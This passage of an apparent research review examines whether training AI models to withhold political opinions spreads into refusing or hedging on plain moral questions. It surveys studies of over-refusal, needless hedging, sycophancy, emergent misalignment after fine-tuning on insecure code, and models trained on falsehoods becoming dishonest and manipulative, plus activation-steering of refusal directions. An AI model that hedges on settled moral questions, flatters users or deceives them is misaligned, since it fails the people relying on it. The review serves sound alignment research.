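*Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* provides a possible example of such a topic-bound habit. Researchers assigned models professional roles and asked how they had acquired their expertise. The models disclosed that they were AI 30.8% of the time as a financial adviser but only 3.5% of the time as a neurosurgeon. The suggested explanation is that the models had learned to give disclaimers about financial advice but not about medicine. If so, a cautious habit learned for finance barely carried over to medicine, where it was at least as necessary. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers did not control the models' training.

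A narrow lesson may also spread more strongly to some situations than to others. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful material such as insecure code and bad medical advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then gave the models 822 varied prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored how evil each answer was. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the model's internal representation. The farther away a prompt was, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. GPT-5.4's scores agreed only moderately with human scores, with a correlation of 0.60.

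Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't switch completely to an evil persona. For comparison, they instructed four models to be evil, and the average correlation with distance was −0.08, against about −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same models. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one model, Olmo, the correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues also never claimed that an assistant is a single persona in every context. The result counts against a complete change of character but is compatible with a partial one that shows most clearly near the training topics.

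If political reticence spreads in the same graded way, the model should probably still be willing to say that cheating a blind customer is wrong, since short-changing someone has little to do with party politics. But distance in a model's internal representation also depends on form. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice or chat, fine-tuning produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. "Is it wrong to cheat a blind customer?" has the same form as "Is it wrong to ban abortion?", so it may be closer to the political examples than its subject suggests. Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and the pattern might differ in reward-based character training.

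### How complete the persona account is

According to Anthropic's summary of their work, Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure that it explains this behaviour completely, or that it will remain a good explanation as developers put more effort into the later stages of training. Longer training gives a model more opportunity to learn behaviour that no character in its pre-training text would show.

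They also think the strictest version of the theory is somewhat too strong. In that version, fine-tuning amounts to updating probabilities, as in the worked example. In one experiment that shows why, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had only to complete the user's sentence about how the coin had landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas across many versions of the test the base model typically gave each about half. Pure text prediction provides no basis for favouring heads. The assistant's preferences had apparently affected words that were supposed to be the user's, so training can affect more than the assistant's own character.

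Other studies they cite have found internal features that appear only after the later stages of training. These made up less than 1% of all features in one study, but they often relate to behaviours such as refusal. A model's refusal to discuss candidates could therefore come partly from something newly learned, rather than from a trait borrowed from a character. If so, asking what sort of person would refuse is a poor way to predict what else the model will refuse.

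The form of a question may trigger some habits. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first replied that this was incorrect and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model was trying to combine the conflicting beliefs that the assistant answers "no" to such questions and that it is knowledgeable. An assistant trained both to withhold judgment and to be frank might similarly open with "people see this differently" and then give a verdict anyway by calling the cheat a thief.

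### What each account predicts

Applied to political reticence, the accounts give different predictions for the blind customer and for other questions.

| Account | Verdicts on the blind customer | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Fewer, if the training replies suit an evader better than a professional | The model also avoids other things an evader would avoid, such as criticising a user's essay |
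| Broad rule is easier to learn | Fewer, however the training replies are worded | Withholding spreads equally after informative replies and after curt ones |
| Rule tied to the topic | No change | Errors occur only on moral questions that sound political |
| Spread by degrees | Slightly fewer | Hedging declines steadily as questions get farther from the training examples |

Varying the political replies would test the two accounts better than adding moral verdicts to the training data. If adding verdicts restored plain answers about the customer, it could have done so by ruling out the evader or by penalizing the broad rule, so the result would fit both accounts. Researchers could instead train one copy of a model to decline partisan questions while explaining the issue fully, and another to decline them with a curt change of subject. Neither copy's training would include moral questions.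 If only the curt copy then hedged about the blind customer, that would support the persona account. If both copies hedged equally, an easily learned broad rule would be the better explanation.

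## Fine-tuning experiments: when training on one topic spreads

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to withhold political opinions and then tested its moral judgment. In the closest experiment, researchers trained a model to take no stance on harmful conduct, but they tested it only on that same topic. In other experiments, the effects of training did spread from one topic to another, but those effects were malicious behavior, a political leaning or answering "I don't know".

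### A model trained to take no stance

Assistants tend to side with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues tested whether training a model to stay neutral would stop this in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 messages in which users admitted or announced something harmful, such as cheating on a girlfriend. The model wrote ten replies to each message, five of them under an instruction to neither endorse nor criticise. Another model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the replies, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the neutral ones. After three rounds of training, the share of neutral replies to 1,000 new messages had risen from 33% to 96%. The trained model told the user who had cheated "Your feelings are valid" and didn't address the cheating.

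Training on a thousand messages can make a small model almost entirely neutral about harmful conduct. It lost few plain condemnations, though, because it had made few before the training. Only 16% of its original replies openly took a side, and about half of those sided with the user. Most of the new neutral replies replaced ones that had implicitly approved of what the user did.

This is direct training rather than spillover, since the training and test messages came from the same collection. The experiment also leaves out direct requests for moral judgment, which matter most here. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a set of Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong, but they didn't train a neutral model for those posts because a reply without a verdict fails that task by definition. Such a reply would also fail someone who asks whether it is wrong to cheat a blind customer.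 Researchers could approximate the missing test of spillover by training the model to be neutral on partisan questions and then giving it the Reddit posts.

Neutrality was harder to train on ordinary advice, even when the training targeted it directly. In a separate model trained the same way on general requests for advice, the share of neutral replies rose from 4% to 45%. Human respondents were neutral about 10% of the time.

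Training for political balance may also leave general hedging unchanged. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge model compares answers about a left-wing and a right-wing topic. The faults it penalizes include "weaponized nuance", citing complexity only where the conclusion is unwelcome. A model that hedges on every topic by citing complexity would probably avoid this penalty, just as it could do well on Paired Prompts.

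### Emergent misalignment and its controls

In the original demonstration of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security holes, and it then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. They also ran a control in which the same insecure code served an educational purpose, such as teaching computer security. Training on that version had little effect, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

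The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what the code implied about the assistant, as the persona selection model would predict. The control suggests that the reason an assistant gives for not ranking candidates could also affect what else the model learns.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four models, using secure code as the control. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

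| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score by at least 25 points. Secure code lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points and Qwen3.5's by about 5, but did not lower the scores of the two GPT models. Fine-tuning on harmless material can therefore change unrelated answers, so comparing a model trained to withhold political opinions only with the original model could be misleading.

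The effect also varies widely between models and datasets. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misalignment in only 0.68% of answers, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 models were fairly resistant to insecure code, but fine-tuning on bad medical advice did misalign one of them. So even if one experiment found no spillover from political reticence, it might still occur in other models or with differently worded training replies.

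Both the training and the tests in these experiments are very different from the blind customer case. The experiments train a model on examples of an assistant doing harm, then test it for malice. An assistant that answered the question about the blind customer by listing ethical traditions would probably still get a high alignment score, because nothing on the list is malicious.

### Narrow training that made answers more extreme

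Costa and Vicente found that training GPT-4o on insecure code raised the share of its moral ratings at either end of a 0-to-5 scale from 19% to 73%. They had each model they tested play 100 characters and rate 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values, ten times each, giving 30,000 ratings per version of a model. A model that had learned to hedge would be expected to choose ratings near the middle of the scale.

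They attribute this to persona-model collapse, a decline in the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. The characters' answers became cruder and less stable. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and item, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave ratings at least four points apart when asked the same thing again. That happened for only two combinations after fine-tuning on secure code, and for none before fine-tuning. In such cases an extreme rating is hardly a firm moral verdict, since the next rating might be at the other end of the scale.

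Training on secure code, the harmless control, raised the share of GPT-4o's ratings at the ends of the scale from 19% to 48%, more than half of the rise to 73% after training on insecure code. But the effect of harmless training depended on the questions. On a personality questionnaire, secure code made almost no difference (27% at the ends, against 30% before fine-tuning), while insecure code raised the share to 60%.

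This experiment counts against the assumption that when narrow training damages a model, it makes the model vaguer. It can't show whether a model abstains, because every prompt required a number. The models were also playing characters rather than answering as themselves. And there is little reason to expect training in political reticence to have the same effect as training on insecure code. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on good medical advice, the characters' average ratings moved slightly closer together, while three harmful datasets moved them further apart.

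### Political leanings that spread between topics

Political training itself can spread, at least to other political topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on right-leaning answers about one topic at a time. They then measured how far the models had moved on five other topics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), and the average gave a stance score *S* for each topic. The overall shift on the topics outside the training was

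√( ⅕ Σ (*S* after training − *S* before training)² )

The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved a long way on topics it had not trained on:

| Topic of the training | Shift on the other five topics | Shift with "general political neurons" frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 |

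The last column comes from an attempt to contain the spread. Zhang and colleagues looked for the neurons (the individual units of a network) whose activity differed most between left-trained and right-trained copies of a model on all six topics, then kept those neurons fixed during fine-tuning. This reduced the average shift across the six training topics from 0.63 to 0.42. Freezing the same number of random neurons didn't reduce it, so the choice of neurons mattered. But most of the spread remained, and for science the method hardly reduced it.

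All six topics are part of the same conflict between left and right. People who hold conservative views on crime often hold them on immigration too, and a model can learn that link from what they write. Silence about elections and silence about theft are less closely linked. If the effects of training follow associations in the pre-training text, a political leaning should therefore spread to other political topics more easily than reticence about politics spreads to moral topics.

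The measurements couldn't have detected hedging. The test prompts called for answers with a political leaning, and the grader could label answers only as left or right. An answer that set out both sides would still have received one of those labels.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

An assistant that tells users "I have no opinions" may be contradicting the model's internal picture of itself. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied this kind of conflict using ordinary facts. They collected wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels from nearly right to nonsensical, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level. None of the answers was harmful. Yet when the training questions were about arithmetic, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training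 on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the worst ones.

After the training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer when it had to choose between options. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between what the model asserts and what it believes causes the misalignment.

The researchers tested the idea on 12 facts from recent news, with two sets of false training data for each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they instructed it to describe a coherent world in which the false outcome was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the coherent descriptions caused less misalignment than training on the assertions. Among models trained on the assertions,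 those that kept more of their belief in the true fact were also more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

This gives some experimental support for training an assistant to say "I don't share opinions on this" rather than "I have no opinions". If the model represents the assistant as having views, training it to deny them resembles the instructed falsehoods. A developer could easily miss the problem because the data would look harmless. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it caught most of the overtly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison.

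Training a model to deny having opinions might not have this effect, because the model may not represent the denial as clearly false, as it does a wrong sum. Training on the mildest arithmetic errors did little harm, so training on a denial that the model represents as only partly false might do little too. Researchers could check how the model represents the denial before training it. They could use the paper's truthfulness probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, to compare "the assistant has views on abortion" with "the assistant has no views on abortion".

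In *Knowingly Wrong*, the traits that grew most in the models trained on wrong answers were dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness. Even a strong effect of this kind would not be what the spillover hypothesis predicts, because an overconfident assistant would be unlikely to give the blind customer a cautious list of perspectives. The paper therefore gives a reason to worry about one wording of political reticence, but more because the assistant might lie than because it might hedge on moral questions.

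### Refusals that stayed with their topic

Two studies are closer to reticence training in one respect, because they trained models to decline. Both used small models built from scratch, so the researchers could control everything the models had learned.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and gave each six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. They trained models on short biographies of half of these people. In fine-tuning, they added questions about people the models had not learned about, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They taught this reply for one kind of attribute, then two, and so on up to six, and tested the model on all six each time.

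A model that had learned to say "I don't know" about some attributes of strangers did not start saying it about other attributes. But the refusals did spread from strangers to people the model had information about. When a surname was a strong clue to an attribute, the models answered fewer questions about these people correctly, and nearly all of the failures were needless refusals rather than wrong answers. By analogy, training an assistant to decline partisan questions might make it decline harmless factual questions about elections without changing its answers about theft.

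In the other study, whether refusal spread from one task to another depended on how the model had first learned the tasks. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained tiny two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. The model had to infer the task from four examples. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout pre-training. Others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep performing the other.

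In 10% of the fine-tuning examples, the model still performed the task it was supposed to keep. Models that had learned the tasks side by side came to refuse that task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while models that had learned them one after the other seldom did.

To see why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between positions in the text. In models that had learned the two tasks side by side, accuracy fell to roughly half on both. The other models lost the ability to copy the first symbol but still copied the last symbol with 99% accuracy. Refusal training built on the parts of the network that already performed the task, so when two tasks shared those parts, training a model to refuse one disturbed the other. The comparison is limited because only 22 of the 100 models trained on both tasks side by side learned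 them properly, and the researchers had to exclude the remaining 78. All 100 of the other models learned both tasks.

Language models presumably learn political and moral judgment from the same newspapers, sermons and online arguments. If the two rely on shared mechanisms, this result suggests that withholding political opinions would spread to moral judgment. The attribute study suggests the opposite, because its refusals stayed within the kind of question the model was trained to refuse. Neither result settles the matter for a large assistant, which can tell an election from a shop but may use overlapping mechanisms to judge both.

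Small models of this kind also had no timid, evasive character to imitate, which the persona account requires, because they were trained only on biographical templates or strings of symbols. The two studies can show how a rule for refusing behaves when no character is involved, but they would miss any spread that occurs because political reticence suggests a certain sort of person.

### Harmful and harmless training data

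The main objection to applying emergent misalignment to political reticence is that the two kinds of training data suggest very different things about the assistant. Sabotaging a customer's program is a sign of bad character, while declining to say which party should win is polite, and many employers require it of their staff. The controls in the insecure-code experiments support this objection. So does *Knowingly Wrong*, where models trained on correct facts gave worrying answers at their usual rate.

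But training on harmless-looking data can also change a model's answers on other topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. Training on right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while left-leaning answers moved it 0.17 to the left. Its answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on 100 answers about music also had political effects, which depended on whether the answers favoured country music or favoured pop, indie and hip-hop.

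These shifts were smaller in other tests. A second model, Gemma-3 12B, moved 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On independent opinion-poll questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Still, the direction was consistent, and the training data was not malicious.

One model was trained on balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. It is especially relevant because balance is close to what developers want on politics. On average it ended up somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-wing connotations. The model may instead have learned to present both sides of everything. Language models usually lean left, and presenting both sides would move a left-leaning model to the right, towards the middle of the scale.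 The scores measure which way a model's answers lean, not how firmly they commit to a view, so they can't show whether the model changed its views or started hedging.

Another of their models did become less willing to contradict people. The researchers trained it on 100 answers about food safety, written in the soothing voice of a wellness magazine. They then gave it messages from users with dangerous delusions and scored how firmly it pushed back, from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the trained one sympathised and called the user's wish to act understandable. The training answers were accurate, so their tone caused the change.

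That experiment is probably the closest match to spillover among those that trained on one topic and tested on another. The training was mild and concerned only food, yet the model withheld corrections in conversations about other things. The result differs from moral hedging because the model sometimes went along with the user instead of staying neutral, and because the questions were about facts and health. Similarly, a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that training models to be warm and friendly made them more sycophantic. Good behavior may also spread between topics. *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a preliminary course project at Harvard, found that training a model on well-aligned answers about bioethics improved its alignment on environmental policy.

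These results suggest that training data can have broad effects without being harmful. Broad effects seem more likely when the data sounds like a recognisable sort of person, such as a free-market economist or a wellness writer. Plain reticence may be too bland to suggest such a person. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the usual tone of a chatbot, the political shift became weaker. Developers teach political reticence in that same tone, and they mix it with a great deal of other training. In a test that mixed in an equal amount of generic assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and the right-trained model lost most of its shift.

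The emergent misalignment results are therefore a poor guide to how much reticence would spread. They are also a poor guide to the kind of change to expect, since nothing in these experiments suggests that a model trained to stay out of elections would become malicious. The effect of framing is more likely to carry over, because it appeared with harmful code, false facts and accurate advice about food. The side effects of fine-tuning itself are also more likely to carry over, and any test of reticence would have to subtract them.

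The economics experiment would be the easiest to extend to the question about the blind customer. Graham and colleagues released their training data, so other researchers could retrain the balanced model and ask it about settled moral questions. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions would serve as controls, since they answer the same 200 questions in the same academic prose but take a side. If only the balanced version stopped saying that cheating the customer is wrong, that would be the first direct evidence that training a model to be balanced on a political subject had made it hedge on moral questions.

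## Inside the model: do refusal, neutrality and hedging share a representation?

Fine-tuning experiments can show that a model's answers changed, but usually not what changed inside it. To study that, researchers can examine the numbers the model computes while it answers. If a model represents withholding a political opinion and withholding a moral verdict similarly, training that strengthens one could easily strengthen the other. Researchers have compared many kinds of refusal this way, and have studied partisanship and personas, but nobody appears to have compared withholding political opinions with withholding moral verdicts.

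### How researchers find a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, which work like the coordinates of a point in space. An activation direction is a line in this space along which a concept or behaviour varies.

The usual way to find a direction is to collect answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write this as

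*v* = mean of *h(x)* over *D*⁺ − mean of *h(x)* over *D*⁻

Here *D*⁺ is the set of answers that show the behaviour, *D*⁻ is the set that don't, and *h(x)* is the model's average activation at one layer while it produces answer *x*. If each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (1, 4) for hedged answers and (3, 1) for plain verdicts, the direction towards hedging would be (1, 4) − (3, 1) = (−2, 3).

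Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

A direction might only reflect a difference in wording or subject, so researchers also test it by steering, that is, adding or removing the direction while the model runs. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that controls a behaviour should increase that behaviour, and removing it should reduce it. Researchers also need to add a random direction of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers.

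A direction that passes these tests can affect the behaviour, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way. Zeng and colleagues caution that a direction that works may not be the only representation of a trait, or a complete one, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it is unclear precisely why steering works. Steering also doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show how fine-tuning would change them.

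Detecting a concept inside a model proves even less. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of nine open models to separate politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers were 100% accurate on their training prompts, but in the model where Frank checked this, so were classifiers trained to separate food from technology or to reproduce randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a classifier can fit almost any set of labels. Only tests on held-out prompts were informative. In those tests, classifiers trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time, while those trained on the true labels were right 73% to 100% of the time.

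### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from refusing to help with crimes to declining requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They computed each direction as the difference between the average activations on 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

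In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions for different kinds of prompt ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt typically had cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain why the directions differ between kinds.

The method may explain some of the similarity between the directions. Ten of the 11 were measured from the same baseline, a pool of ordinary prompts. If the averages for the baseline and two other groups of prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the baseline to the two groups then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the two groups have nothing special in common. A cosine of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

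The kind closest to asking a model for its own view is one that Joad and colleagues call "humanizing", meaning requests that treat the model as a person. Its direction was much closer to those for impossible or unanswerable requests than to the one for core safety refusals:

| Kind of request | Cosine with "humanizing" |
|---|---|
| Indeterminate, with no answer that the model could establish | 0.68 |
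| Unsupported, such as transcribing audio | 0.62 |
| Professional advice the model isn't qualified to give | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.46 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.33 |
| Core safety refusals | 0.23 |

The humanizing category is a poor stand-in for political opinions, though. Joad and colleagues say its prompts presuppose that the model has a body. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many separate, often interpretable features, and had another model label the features. The features specific to the humanizing prompts concerned stock tips and exact predictions of the future. A model can't describe its childhood because it never had one, but it could easily write a sentence endorsing a candidate, and it declines because its developers trained it to. The table therefore suggests where a model might represent "I have no opinions", but is weaker evidence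 of where it represents "I don't share opinions on this".

The directions differed, but steering along them had similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that Gemma refused half of each group without steering. At the highest strength, steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The humanizing direction raised refusals of harmless prompts to 97%.

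This is the study's best evidence for the spillover hypothesis, because it means that pushing a model towards one kind of refusal can push it towards refusing everything. But the effect was less uniform at lower steering strengths. At one moderate setting, Gemma refused 38% of harmless prompts when steered along the humanizing direction and 82% when steered along the unqualified-advice direction. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate. Political training would presumably push a model much less strongly than the strongest steering did, and developers also train models not to refuse harmless requests.

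The features also suggest that different kinds of refusal have a common core and separate parts. At a middle layer of Gemma, any two kinds shared at least 767 of the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma's activations, the model still declined 34% to 45% of the prompts in the humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported categories, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

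### A refusal can contain a verdict

Refusing a request is different from withholding a moral judgment. Joad and colleagues unintentionally illustrated this when they asked a steered model how to steal money from an old lady. Steering with the humanizing direction produced a refusal with no moral judgment, in which the model replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Steering with the direction for inappropriate topics produced a refusal that called the theft "morally reprehensible".

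*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals based on how people decline requests, makes a similar distinction. When a model refuses on ethical grounds, it implicitly judges the act to be wrong, so a model trained to refuse more often could condemn more often too. The blind customer example concerns whether a model declines to judge the cheating, which is separate from whether it would decline to help with it.

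A model can also keep refusing while the reason it gives changes. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for the two kinds of request had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Khindkar and Povarova then added a direction for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about itself. The model kept refusing, but its use of words and phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 with a random direction. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model said it could not provide information that might be used to harm others.

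The experiment used only ten prompts about the model itself, and adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much weaker effect. Still, it shows that the decision to refuse can be separated from the stated reason. If withholding an opinion works the same way, a model might extend that decision from elections to theft and give a new reason that suits the subject. For example, it might decline to judge the case of the blind customer by saying that ethical traditions differ.

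### "I don't know" and "I shouldn't say"

Moral hedging often sounds like uncertainty, while political reticence follows a rule about what to say. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a similar contrast between refusing because the answer is unknown and refusing because answering would be harmful or invade someone's privacy.

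Their main contribution was a set of 213 groups of four prompts, with every prompt in a group sharing a topic and format. In one group, for example, one prompt might ask how to find the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another might ask how to find the number of a real private individual. Each of these had its own control, a nearly identical prompt that the model could properly answer. Because the two directions used separate baselines, the triangle problem doesn't arise in the same way.

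The researchers tested three open models and a version of each that they had further trained in both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with a common baseline.

The overlap was unequal, however. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish prompts that call for a safety refusal from their controls. When tested on the prompts about unknown facts, it was right 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on unknown facts was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. Something learned from one kind of refusal may therefore apply to another without the reverse being true.

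According to Son and colleagues, the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. In their analysis, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". Safety refusals and knowledge refusals differed markedly only in the last layers, where safety refusals favoured words like "illegal" and "privacy" and knowledge refusals favoured words like "presently".

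If political reticence and moral hedging worked the same way, political training might strengthen a shared commitment to withhold, and the model's last layers would then supply a reason that fits the question. But an assistant that lists ethical traditions instead of beginning with "sorry" has committed to answering and then left out the verdict. The shared mechanism may therefore better explain a model saying "I'd rather not comment on ethical questions" than a model writing a balanced essay on cheating blind people.

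In the same study, models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Training in the opposite order avoided this. How far refusal training spreads may depend on what the model learned before it, as it did in the tiny models of Bruijns and colleagues.

### Political topics and harmful requests

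The closest comparison between a political habit and another kind of refusal comes from research on political censorship. Frank computed one direction for topics that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and another for harmful requests. The two directions were almost at right angles in models from three developers, with cosines of about 0.05, but in a fourth developer's model the cosine reached 0.93 in the early layers. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports changing one Qwen model's refusals on political topics while the model continued to refuse harmful requests.

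These results suggest that political training can remain separate from other refusals, but whether it does depends on the model. The results also concern a different behaviour from withholding political opinions. Frank's political direction separates sensitive subjects from ordinary ones, not withheld opinions from stated ones, and the censored models often withheld facts, which a politically reticent assistant is supposed to provide.

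In Frank's account, a model detects a subject, "routes" it to a learned policy, and produces an answer. Detection is easy, but routing differs between models. When Frank asked four models about Tiananmen in Chinese, the subject was equally detectable in all four, but one gave party propaganda, one gave facts, one made things up and one deflected.

This weakens one argument against spillover. A capable model can distinguish a question about an election from one about a shop, but it may still treat them the same way unless training ties the reticence to politics alone. In Frank's terms, spillover would be a routing error in which the model correctly identifies the blind customer's case as a matter of ordinary honesty but still applies the policy for elections.

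Counting refusals can miss this kind of change. In one model family, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers became more slanted towards the party's account. Similarly, a model could never refuse a moral question and still give no verdicts.

### What training did to partisanship in Llama

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) studied political neutrality directly by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Tam had already used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the assistant version that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters, and measured where each fell along that direction.

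| | Before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest partisan score | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Distinct features active across the 84 prompts | 706 | 244 |
| "Medicare for All would..." | "be a disaster for the American people" | A neutral description of the proposal |

The training narrowed the spread of scores to less than a third of its original size, but the partisan direction remained. Tam concludes that the training disconnected partisanship from the model's answers without removing it. To test this, Tam added a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric while each version completed a sentence about federal diversity programmes. The original version called the programmes "a joke", whereas the assistant described them neutrally.

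The disconnection can't be complete, because strengthening the whole partisan direction reversed some of the assistant's stances in earlier work. Comparing the scores is also a problem, because Tam found the direction in the assistant version, and it may not measure partisanship as well in the original.

Some of the changes from training clearly extended beyond political answers, which matters for spillover. The assistant used 65% fewer distinct features across all 84 prompts, political and non-political. One feature contributed most to its partisan score on 83 of them. The tweets that activated this feature most came mainly from Republicans and covered widely varied topics, but they shared a format of numbered points, citations and formal language. So a feature for formal, structured style was active on nearly every subject.

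An answer in that style can still give a verdict, such as a numbered list of five reasons why cheating is wrong. Many parts of assistant training could have produced the style. Tam compared a model before and after all of that training, so the study can't isolate the effect of teaching political neutrality.

One of the everyday prompts was "The best way to cook a steak is...". The original model recommended searing the meat and finishing it in the oven. The assistant first said it was a matter of "personal preference" and then listed several methods. Tam treats this prompt as a control, because both versions gave practical cooking advice and had almost the same partisan score. But the assistant's opening resembles its answers about abortion and other disputes, so it could be a sign that hedging had spread beyond politics.

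One example proves little, and taste in steak is a matter of preference. The formal-style feature was also the largest contributor on every prompt except this one, so it is unlikely to explain the opening. A better test would use the same format for a question with a clear answer, such as "Cheating a blind customer is...". It would be much more worrying if the assistant called that a matter of personal preference too.

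### Having a verdict and stating it

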